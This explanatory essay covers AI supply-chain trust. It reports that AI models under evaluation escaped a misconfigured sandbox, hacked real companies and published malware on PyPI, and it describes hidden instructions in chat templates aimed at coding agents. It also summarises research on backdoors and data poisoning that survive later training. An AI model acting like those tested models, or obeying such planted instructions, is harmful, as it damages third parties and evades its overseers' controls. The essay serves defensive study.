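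Anthropic was the first of the four developers to disclose the problem. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that all three incidents involved Irregular's test environment. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) reported the same kind of misconfiguration at Irregular. Meta followed, and Irregular described its case as the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Google had not announced its own incidents, which dated from May, but confirmed them in September after a newspaper report. Irregular attributed these to the same problem, according to *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test But Stopped*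 (ETV Bharat, 2026).

The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach. This appears to be a mistake, since OpenAI says that the two are separate and that the breach happened in an internal evaluation.

The laboratories relied on Irregular to keep the tests sealed off, and none is known to have noticed the open connection before late July, although Anthropic's earliest incident was in April. The failures were rare enough to miss, with six affected runs among the 141,006 Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic searched only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It identified its incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Sharing a supplier had exposed competing companies to the same fault, but it also meant one customer's review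 could alert the others within days.

The accounts differ on how much the four cases had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the public disclosures to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company shared its name with a real website. Anthropic describes three scenarios, only one of which fits that account. The simplest way to reconcile the two is that the open connection was the common cause and the shared name then caused trouble for several customers. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not specify how many incidents there were in total, so nobody outside the companies knows the full extent of the failure.

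The organisations whose systems the models entered suffered from other companies' dependence on Irregular. They were neither suppliers nor customers in these tests and had not agreed to any part of the arrangement.

### A poisoned package and a data vendor

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026, attackers published versions of it that contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* traces the attack to a compromised security scanner. LiteLLM's users probably gave little thought to which scanner its maintainers ran, and may not have known about it.

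One of the victims was Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The chain of dependence ran from a security scanner to LiteLLM, from LiteLLM to Mercor, and from Mercor to at least three competing AI companies. Even if these companies had banned LiteLLM from their own computers, they could still have been exposed through Mercor's.

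The companies may have lost closely guarded information about how they train their models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, citing WIRED, says that Meta suspended its work with the start-up indefinitely. It is uncertain how much the attackers took. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples, but Mercor did not say whether its customers' data was included.

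Estimates of the total damage also warrant caution. The AI-written summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives figures of 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. TechRadar also reports more than 2,500 organisations, and Mercor's "thousands" is at least consistent with this.

In October, an attacker released another malicious version of LiteLLM. According to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, the company behind LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing a master key in May. It noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key, which the attacker later used to gain control of the project's code repositories. The malicious version stayed online for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. The malware ran whenever the Python programming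 language started on an infected machine, even for programs that had nothing to do with LiteLLM.

The number of victims is probably lower than 49,000, since one organisation can download a package many times, and none had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote. Many more could have been affected. Nolan reported in April that people typically downloaded LiteLLM millions of times a day, and at two million a day, two hours would bring about 167,000 downloads. If that rate still held in October, most users received another version, perhaps because their projects specify exactly which version to install. Like the hospital with its copied file, such a project is protected from a malicious update but will also miss an urgent repair until somebody changes the setting.

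### When a supplier changes hands

A supplier can also become a problem without any fault or attack if its ownership changes. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, for a 49% stake. Cen and colleagues' records show that Scale AI had been preparing data for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which compete with Meta.

Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the largest model hub (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). Nvidia also publishes its own models, so other companies would be distributing theirs through a competitor's site, and some of them also buy Nvidia's chips. In Cen and colleagues' network of supply relationships, 942 organisations are within two steps downstream of Hugging Face.

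The purchase does not affect files that people have already downloaded. Nvidia has promised not to close the site, and the hospital's assistant would run as before even if it did. But people who chose Hugging Face when it was independent had no vote on the sale, and the new owner could change what the hub charges for, which models it displays first and how strictly it checks uploads. Users could move to another hub and easily copy the files, but the links, download counts and accounts that help people find a model are much harder to move. So far nothing suggests that Nvidia intends to use this power against its competitors.

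### When dependence is the safer choice

Despite these failures, most developers would be worse off if they made more of their parts themselves. The hospital's three technicians could not write a loading library as reliable as one that many programmers have used and corrected for years. Cen and colleagues see specialisation as the reason supply chains arise, because an organisation that does one thing all the time gets better at it.

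Some services also lose their value when a company provides them to itself. Anthropic says it hires outside evaluators because their assessments are independent and their tests are more varied than it could build alone. If it had brought all its testing in-house after July, it would have ended its dependence on Irregular but lost the independent assessments. In-house testing does not guarantee containment either, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

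The claim that shared parts receive more scrutiny is only partly right, because scrutiny seems to work best after a fault has begun to cause damage. During one of the incidents at Irregular, an Anthropic model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, which protected all later users, although 15 systems had already run it. An obscure package on a private server might have stayed there for months. The record is poorer before damage begins. The exposed LiteLLM key remained valid for about five months, and some of the best-funded AI companies used Irregular's tests without noticing the open connection. Having many users helps only if some of them check, as Gu and colleagues found in 2017 with the mismatched fingerprint of a popular model.

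How much safer a shared part has to be than separate ones depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. In the example of 100 products, if harm is proportional to the number of failures, a shared part is preferable as soon as its chance of a fault is below the 1% of the separate parts. If harm instead grows with the square of the number of failures, because neighbours can no longer help one another, the expected harm is 10,000q for a shared part with fault probability q, and 1.99 for the separate parts. The shared part is then better only if q is below about 0.02%, a fiftieth of the fault probability of each separate part.

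The first assumption is close enough for a tool that drafts marketing copy, and a good specialist supplier is nearly always the right choice there. Emergency triage is closer to the second assumption. A hospital can still use the same assistant as its neighbours and avoid some of this risk if its nurses can go back to assessing patients themselves as soon as the assistant fails.

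## Inherited trust: relying on a part because of where it seems to come from

Nurses can take over from a triage assistant only after somebody notices that it has failed. Until then, the hospital relies on it. Apart from the test on 500 old cases, the hospital's reasons for trusting it have little to do with the model file itself. The technicians recognise the company behind the base model, they found the file on a well-known hub, and many people had downloaded the adapter that went into it.

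### Trust with and without a check

The technicians' trust in the file is inherited trust, because it comes from the company's name, the hub and other people's downloads, not from a check of the file. Verified trust is based on evidence about a particular part, such as a reading of its code, a test of its behaviour or a signature that ties the exact file to its maker. Most users have both kinds. The hospital verified that the assistant mostly agrees with its senior nurses, but did not verify the file's origin.

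Reputation is what people believe about a supplier because of its past conduct. It is often a good reason to use the supplier's work, provided the work really is the supplier's. Suppose that 99% of a careful company's models are sound, that a file bearing its name has a 90% chance of being genuine, and that fakes are never sound. Then:

P(the file is sound) = 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.891

Even if all the company's models were perfect, the figure would rise only to 0.90. Nearly all the risk comes from the chance that someone else made the file. The company's reputation doesn't reduce that chance and may increase it, because forgers have more reason to use a respected name.

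Inherited trust also differs from ignorance. A nurse who uses the assistant may not know that it has outside suppliers, whereas the technicians know this and think they have good reasons to accept the file. Having such reasons can be worse than having none, because someone who knew nothing about the file's origin might hesitate and look into it.

A part can gain trust in five ways: through a familiar name, descent from a respected base model, presence on a known hub, popularity, or the default settings of the software that loads it. Each of these failed at least once in 2026. If asked why they trusted the file, the technicians could mention any of the first four. They would probably not mention the default settings, because the loading library's developers chose those and the technicians may never have looked at them.

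### A copied name and invented popularity

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under an account called Open-OSS. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a post by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the copy's model card matched OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to start the model by running a script from the repository. On Windows, that script downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The malicious step was in a function whose name suggested an integrity check, which might have reassured anyone who skimmed the code.

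The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and it has good evidence for the likes. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern. The downloads have no such breakdown, so it is unclear how many came from real people, or how many of those people ran the script.

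Inflated download counts can attract real users by putting a repository on the trending list, where people who never searched for it will see it. Comparing the account's name with that of OpenAI's official account would have exposed the fake in seconds. But someone who thinks a quarter of a million others have already downloaded a model may see little point in checking it.

### Borrowed ancestors

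Some of the accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed a user who had uploaded six other repositories on 24 April, with a nearly identical malicious script. Their titles named well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and two were described as versions of existing models, one merged and one distilled. People who would be wary of an unknown model might accept a version of a famous one from someone they don't know.

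Another attacker used the same approach in November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by JFrog, a software security company. A new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2, but instead of weights, the files contained a program for stealing credentials. Five hours later the same account, under a different name, published a supposed version of Mistral 7B. It had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

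Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the fakes. The agent made a basic mistake, exposing its own passwords during its first test. Even so, if agents can do this work, fake derivatives of famous models will cost attackers very little to produce.

### What presence on the hub shows

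Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face, and criminals have used the site as free storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes attackers who distributed malware from the hub and kept stolen data in private datasets there. Hugging Face does use outside companies' scanners to look for dangerous files, so a model on the hub has had more scrutiny than a file on a random website. How much this helps depends on what the scanners look for.

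On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five were malicious. Those five had 2,428 downloads in total, probably by a smaller number of people.

All five were GGUF files, the usual format for language models that people run on their own computers. Such a file includes a chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. Two accounts had tampered with these templates. One of them, Mir2k, hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of two model files, beyond the point where loading software stops reading. The templates in these files were harmless at first, but a few days later Mir2k replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin each answer with a command.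 A user who copied and ran that command would start the hidden program. The other account published three models whose templates inserted hidden instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), neither antivirus software nor scanners for dangerous file formats flagged the live files. ThreatRoundup also reports that the account Mir2k had created 12 empty repositories named after models expected to be released soon. The names could attract people who searched for those models on release day.

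The change of template also shows how quickly a check can go out of date. A technician who read one of Mir2k's templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it, but by the next evening anyone who downloaded the model on that technician's recommendation would have received a different file.

### A safety setting that failed

Some models need custom code as well as weights. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and sound, is supposed to block this code by default. It stops with an error message that gives the code's location, and it should continue only if the user has turned on a setting called trust_remote_code. A user who leaves the setting off can therefore expect that no stranger's code will run.

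*FaceHugger*, by Zaban and Shani (2026) of the security company Zafran, describes several situations in which Diffusers checked for custom code early in loading but could later run code that the check had missed. In a variant found by another researcher, the user takes a model from one repository and the code that runs it from another. Diffusers searched for code in the model's repository, found none, and then ran the code from the other repository. An attacker could also change a repository between the check and the download. This gap lasted only about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests, so an attacker would have needed a popular repository and enough time for a download to fall within the gap.

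OSV's advisory for one group of these flaws, *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), confirms that code could run even when the user had kept the safe default, and rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. Hugging Face released a corrected version on 30 April, six weeks after Zafran's report and three months before Zaban and Shani published the details. They describe no real attack that used the flaws, but Diffusers has roughly seven million downloads a month, so many people had been relying on the setting.

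The Hacker News (2026) reported that the maintainers advised users who could not update immediately to load models only from fully trusted, audited sources. The advice was reasonable, but most users cannot follow it. They were relying on the default because they were not going to audit anything.

Zaban and Shani found a similar weakness in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. After a user had approved a repository's code, the repository's owner could replace it, and Transformers would sometimes run the new code after printing a warning. They suspect that users would pay less attention to the warning if the repository had a good reputation, which is plausible, though nobody has tested it.

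### Whether trust passes along a chain

Much inherited trust depends on the inference that if I trust A, and A relies on B, then I can rely on B. The hospital trusts the start-up, and the start-up built on the large company's base model, so the hospital feels safe with the base model too. This inference has some merit, because the start-up probably knows more about language models than the hospital does and would lose customers if the base model turned out to be bad.

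The inference is sound only if A really relies on B and has grounds for doing so. The first condition failed for the model called "Llama" that contained no Llama. The second fails if A accepted B because of a download count, since a user who trusts A then has no better evidence for B than that count. This is probably common, since Ajibode and colleagues found that fewer than a third of model producers had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

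The user must also have the same version of B that A examined, a condition that Mir2k's later templates would have broken. And A's purpose must be at least as demanding as the user's. For example, Hugging Face tests its own software with a very small image generator whose weights, judging by the model's name, are random. Hugging Face is right to use it for testing, but it would not produce usable pictures.

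Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic counterexample in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Thompson described one that adds a secret password to the Unix login program when translating it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would find this trick, so he added a second, which makes the compiler insert both tricks whenever it translates a new version of itself. After one such translation, Thompson could delete both tricks from the source code. Every later compiler built from this one would still contain them, although the source code of the compiler and the login program would look clean.

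A cautious user could read all the source code in this example and still be deceived, because the fault came from an earlier compiler that was no longer visible. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect people who process it with tools they did not make, so they ultimately have to trust other people. The hospital's list of seven outside parts omits one such tool, the program the volunteer group used to compress the model.

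The comparison between compilers and models is imperfect. Thompson's compiler reproduces its malicious code exactly, whereas retraining can weaken a model's backdoor, as it did with the Swedish traffic signs in BadNets. But compilers are easier to check, because a programmer can compile the same source code with an independent compiler and use the result to test the original. Nobody outside the developer can repeat the training of a model whose data is secret.

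Even without an attacker, doubt accumulates along a chain. Suppose it has six links, and each is sound with an independent probability of 0.95. The probability that all six are sound is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

A user who is comfortable with each link should therefore expect the whole chain to fail about one time in four. For the whole chain to reach 0.95, each link would need about 0.991. A chain of forty links at 0.95 each, roughly as long as the longest family lines on Hugging Face, comes to 0.13.

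The 0.95 figure is invented, and real links are seldom independent. A six-link chain would be sound with probability 0.95 if its faults always occurred together, and 0.70 if they never overlapped. The independent case is closer to the bottom of this range. Testing the finished model directly can also make up for weak links. The hospital's 500 test cases are evidence of ordinary accuracy no matter how many people handled the file, but the hospital still relies on everyone in the chain for assurance that the model has no backdoor.

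### Flagged models in five thousand projects

Inherited trust is justified only if someone in the chain has checked the part. Nguyen and colleagues looked for such checks in the code of people who use models. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scanner had flagged as unsafe by January 2026 and searched GitHub for their names. They found 21,313 references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%), spread across 5,040 repositories.

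These figures are less alarming than they seem, because a flagged model may be harmless. Many of the models were flagged because their file format can run code when a program loads the file. Of the 289 flagged models whose use Nguyen and colleagues analysed most closely, 237 were flagged for this type of risk and none for a backdoor. The most frequently mentioned model in the whole study, with 976 references, is the tiny image generator that Hugging Face uses for its own tests.

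An earlier search by JFrog had a similar result, finding about 100 models that performed hidden actions when loaded, according to an Ars Technica report relayed in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024). Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. A reference to a model in a project's code also doesn't prove that the project ever loads the model.

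Nguyen and colleagues also studied how programmers load flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 of the repositories, leaving out test files, traced what each program does with the model's name, and looked for recurring patterns. Some programmers pass the name directly to a loading function, while others first store it in a variable or send it through a function of their own. Some programs load the model only if a condition holds, but these conditions are practical, such as whether the file is already on the disk. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's origin or hash.

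Some developers may check models in ways the study did not detect. The method finds habits that many projects share, so it would miss an unusual project with its own careful check, and some developers may have examined the model by hand before writing any code. The sample also consists entirely of projects that use flagged models. A developer who looked up the flags might well have chosen another model and been left out, so the results may not apply to more careful developers.

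Nguyen and colleagues also found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could let the flagged weakness take effect. Of these, 533 involved code that runs when the model is loaded. In 272 of those, the programmer used a loading function that had no safeguard, and in the other 261, left out or turned off an available safeguard.

Some of the 261 are probably safe on an up-to-date computer. They include commands that load a file with PyTorch, a widely used AI library, without specifying a particular protective setting. According to ThreatRoundup, PyTorch turns that setting on by default from version 2.6, so the same line of code may be dangerous with an old version but safe with a new one. Inherited trust helps the programmer here, because updating the library provides the protection even if the programmer never thought about it.

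Of the 3,765 flagged models in the study that listed a parent model, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. The scanner may have missed problems in some of the other parents. Still, the risk appears to have been introduced in the derived version in most cases, so a clean parent is weak evidence that its descendants are clean.

### When a signal is worth relying on

Nobody can check everything, and most of the time nothing bad happens to people who don't. Five malicious repositories out of 3,273,389 is about one in 650,000. Someone who picked models at random and spent an hour checking each would, on average, work full time for more than two centuries before reaching one of the five.

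This ratio understates the danger. Düzgün's tool looks for poisoned templates and hidden data, so it would miss a backdoor in the weights, and two days before the scan Hugging Face had removed the 13 repositories that JFrog found. Users are also more likely to come across a fake than if they chose at random, because they search for famous names and look at trending lists, and attackers place their fakes there. A scan of the whole hub, like Düzgün's, can do some checks for everybody at once, but only for faults that a program can recognise.

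Reputation was a better guide in these cases than one might expect. None of the malicious models came from the official account of a company whose name it used. A user who downloaded models only from those accounts would have avoided them all without inspecting any files.

The official account was a better guide than the model card or the likes because it is much harder to fake. An attacker will fake a signal if doing so costs less than the attacker expects to gain from being trusted. A useful signal is therefore one that an honest supplier can give cheaply and an impostor cannot. Bayes' rule shows how much such a signal should change a user's mind:

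odds that the file is genuine = earlier odds × P(signal if genuine) ÷ P(signal if fake)

Suppose the odds are initially 9 to 1 that a file is genuine. Genuine models and competent fakes all have convincing model cards, so seeing one leaves the odds at about 9 to 1. If 90% of genuine files come from the official account but only 0.1% of fakes do, finding the file there multiplies the odds by 900, to 8,100 to 1. These percentages are invented, but they show why many signals that are easy to fake can be weaker evidence than one that is hard to fake.

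| Signal | What an impostor needs | What it shows if genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model card | A copy of somebody else's | What the maker claims about the model |
| Famous base model in the title | Nothing | Which ancestor the model has |
| Hundreds of likes | Several hundred automated accounts | That other people liked the model |
| Official account of a known organisation | Control of the account, or of the hub | Who published the file |
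| Years of use by people who test the part | Years of good work, or control of the account that did it | That those people found no serious fault |

A signal that is hard to fake can still be irrelevant to what the user needs to know. An official account shows who published a model, but not how well the publisher keeps records. Even well-known verified organisations did badly in Jewitt and colleagues' check of licence documents.

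Attackers can also take over a genuine source. In October, even LiteLLM users who accepted only the project's official release could receive malware. The more people rely on a signal, the more an attacker can gain by faking or stealing it, so the effort required may no longer deter them.

The best available signal for the hospital's file is the large company's official account, which shows only that the company published the base model. It does not show what the start-up, the anonymous adapter author and the volunteer group did afterwards. The start-up could lose customers if it is careless, and the volunteer group has a name that people recognise. The adapter's author could abandon the account and open another, so the hospital has very little reason to trust that person's work without testing it.

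## What a model takes over from the models and data it was built from

Anyone who trusts a derived model because of its ancestor assumes that the ancestor's good qualities have survived and that somebody would have noticed any bad ones. The hospital expects its triage assistant, a compressed file, to be about as careful as the large company's base model. It also expects that a serious flaw in the base model, the start-up's version or the adapter would have been found by now. Whether each assumption holds depends on the property, because code, learned behaviour and legal duties pass to the next owner in different ways.

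### Code in the model's files

Some model files contain commands, stored outside the weights, that run when the file is loaded. When a developer fine-tunes such a model and saves the result, the software normally writes only the new weights to a new file, without the commands. By then, the commands have already run on the developer's computer. Merging, compression and distillation also produce new files, so the commands spread mostly when someone uploads a copy of the original file.

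Developers tend to keep the risky format. Nguyen and colleagues found that only four of the 24 models that others had fine-tuned from the popular sentiment classifier had switched to safetensors, a format that stores numbers without code. Several of the other 20 set off scanner warnings, and across the whole study a scanner flagged 43 of 419 derivatives.

A new owner can check for such commands fairly easily by scanning the file or accepting only safetensors. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that neither precaution covers learned behaviour. Repackaging can also introduce new code, such as a tampered chat template, so the hospital needs to check the volunteer group's file even if the start-up's was clean.

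### A backdoor from 250 documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the weights or by adding documents to the training data, much of which developers collect from the public web. Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which made large models seem fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their training text is more than an attacker could easily supply.

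Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a poisoning attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

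With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it did not work. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The share was 0.0035% for the 600-million-weight model, about 22 times as high, yet the effect was about the same. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests as usual and its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

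Gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and the largest model in the study is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, and they did not test whether one would survive the fine-tuning developers normally do before release. Their results make it more plausible that somebody could poison the hospital's base model, but are not evidence that anybody has.

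### What later training does to a backdoor

The hospital's file went through two rounds of training after the base model, and the start-up might hope that its own round removed anything bad. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether later training does this, using three coding models. They gave each model a backdoor that made it issue a malicious command when a trigger appeared. Then they trained it as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning on harmless tasks and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. They repeated the test with backdoors prepared to last longer.

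| Size of model (weights) | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors had worked every time before the harmless training. Fine-tuning removed most of their effect, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. Some of the effect probably survived because the harmless tasks never contained the trigger, so the training never directly corrected the response to it.

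The owner's usual tests would not have revealed the difference. Both 7-billion-weight models ended up solving 9% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, and no backdoor fired in the 100 tests without a trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained to sort news articles. Its backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after this training. Its accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model with a clean ancestor.

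An owner who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second, known backdoor in a compromised model and then trained it away, hoping to remove the original as well. In 115 experiments on one 8-billion-weight model, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. Training the second one away cut the original's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Huang and colleagues could confirm this because they knew the original trigger, but an owner who doesn't know it cannot be sure that the method has worked.

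The hospital's 500 test cases would help very little. If a trigger occurred by chance in one nurse's note in 10,000, the probability that at least one test case contained it would be:

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

An attacker can make this close to zero by choosing a phrase that no nurse would write.

### Visible bias and hidden traits

Ordinary biases are easier to find because they affect ordinary cases. Suppose the model that wrote the practice notes treated chest pain as less urgent in women. The adapter would learn this from the notes, and merging and compression would probably preserve it. The hospital could find the bias by checking the assistant's ratings for men and women separately.

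For smaller groups it may have too few cases. If the assistant underrates 20% of patients in a group that makes up 50 of the 500 test cases, but only 10% of everyone else, the standard error of the measured difference is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 450) ≈ 0.058

The true difference of 10 percentage points is only 1.7 standard errors, so a conventional statistical test would miss it more often than not.

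Training data written by a model could also pass on a trait that nobody would find by reading the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in experiments first reported in 2025 and later published in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a teacher model, based on GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered the sequences and fine-tuned another copy of the same base model on them. MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) reports that this student model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without the training. Teachers with harmful tendencies passed those on too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

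Their explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. In a simplified version, let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training penalises the square of this difference, one small step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

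d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, even if the training inputs have nothing to do with owls. If the student and teacher start from different weights, d is no longer a small change and the approximation fails.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence inside two open models. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift. When they removed the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student hardly picked up the preference.

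The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter. The hospital's file includes an adapter, so this finding does not rule out the effect there. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. A tester who uses a different prompt could therefore easily miss the trait.

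### Why the base model has to be on record

Early experiments found transfer only between models with a shared base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) have since shown that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They trained student models on number sequences from teacher models with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students trained on neutral sequences. Most of the models belonged to Pythia, a family of small research models. The researchers found some transfer even when they trained all the weights.

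| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increases are in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. In these tests, transfer was far stronger when the teacher and student shared a base model, but it can still occur when their bases differ. A shared base gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text. Those probabilities included the ones for animal names, which explains much of the transfer. Tang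 and colleagues tested only simple preferences, mostly in very small models, so the figures may not apply to a medical model.

Filtering the data for suspicious content is not a dependable defence. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier experiments found that hidden traits can survive even a faithful paraphrase of the data. Testing the student model for the teacher model's traits may also fail, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a student can acquire a trait different from its teacher's.

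This leaves records of origin as one of the few ways to judge the risk. The hospital should worry more about hidden traits if the model that wrote the practice notes shares a base with the start-up's model, but it cannot tell whether this is so because it does not know which model wrote the notes. Knowing the product's name might not be enough. When Cursor released Composer 2 without naming its base, someone who used it to write training data for a Kimi model could not have known that the two models were related. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that Cloud and colleagues also concluded that safety checks should look at where models and their training data come from.

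### Memorised data and the case of LAION-5B

A model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later. If the start-up's medical texts included real patients' records, a later user might extract a name or a diagnosis from the hospital's model file. Fine-tuning and compression can make this less likely but are not designed to prevent it. A distilled student learns such details only from its teacher's answers. The new owner can test whether the model reproduces a passage it already has, but it can't test for one it doesn't suspect is there.

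Illegal material in a dataset may be discovered only after models have been trained on it, as happened with LAION-5B. The German non-profit LAION released this list of 5.85 billion web links to images, with captions, in 2022. Developers downloaded the images themselves, and early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of the collection. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. He had relied largely on automated comparison with databases of known abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of the entries.

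LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it published a new version without 2,236 suspect links. This helped developers who trained models afterwards, but deleting a link does not reverse the adjustments that an image has already caused in an existing model's weights. The only sure way to remove them is to train the model again without the image. Runway, the company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, took the model off Hugging Face the same month, but other people already had copies of the weights and of the many adapters built on them.

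About one in 1.8 million entries was suspect. Thiel thought they had probably influenced the generator's output, but that their number did not show by how much. The poisoning experiments are a reason not to dismiss such a small share, although all 250 poisoned documents taught the same behaviour and the images had no common purpose. Developers who had recorded LAION-5B as a source could at least tell that the discovery concerned them. If someone finds illegal material in a medical dataset, the hospital will not know whether the start-up used that dataset.

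### Safety training that wears off

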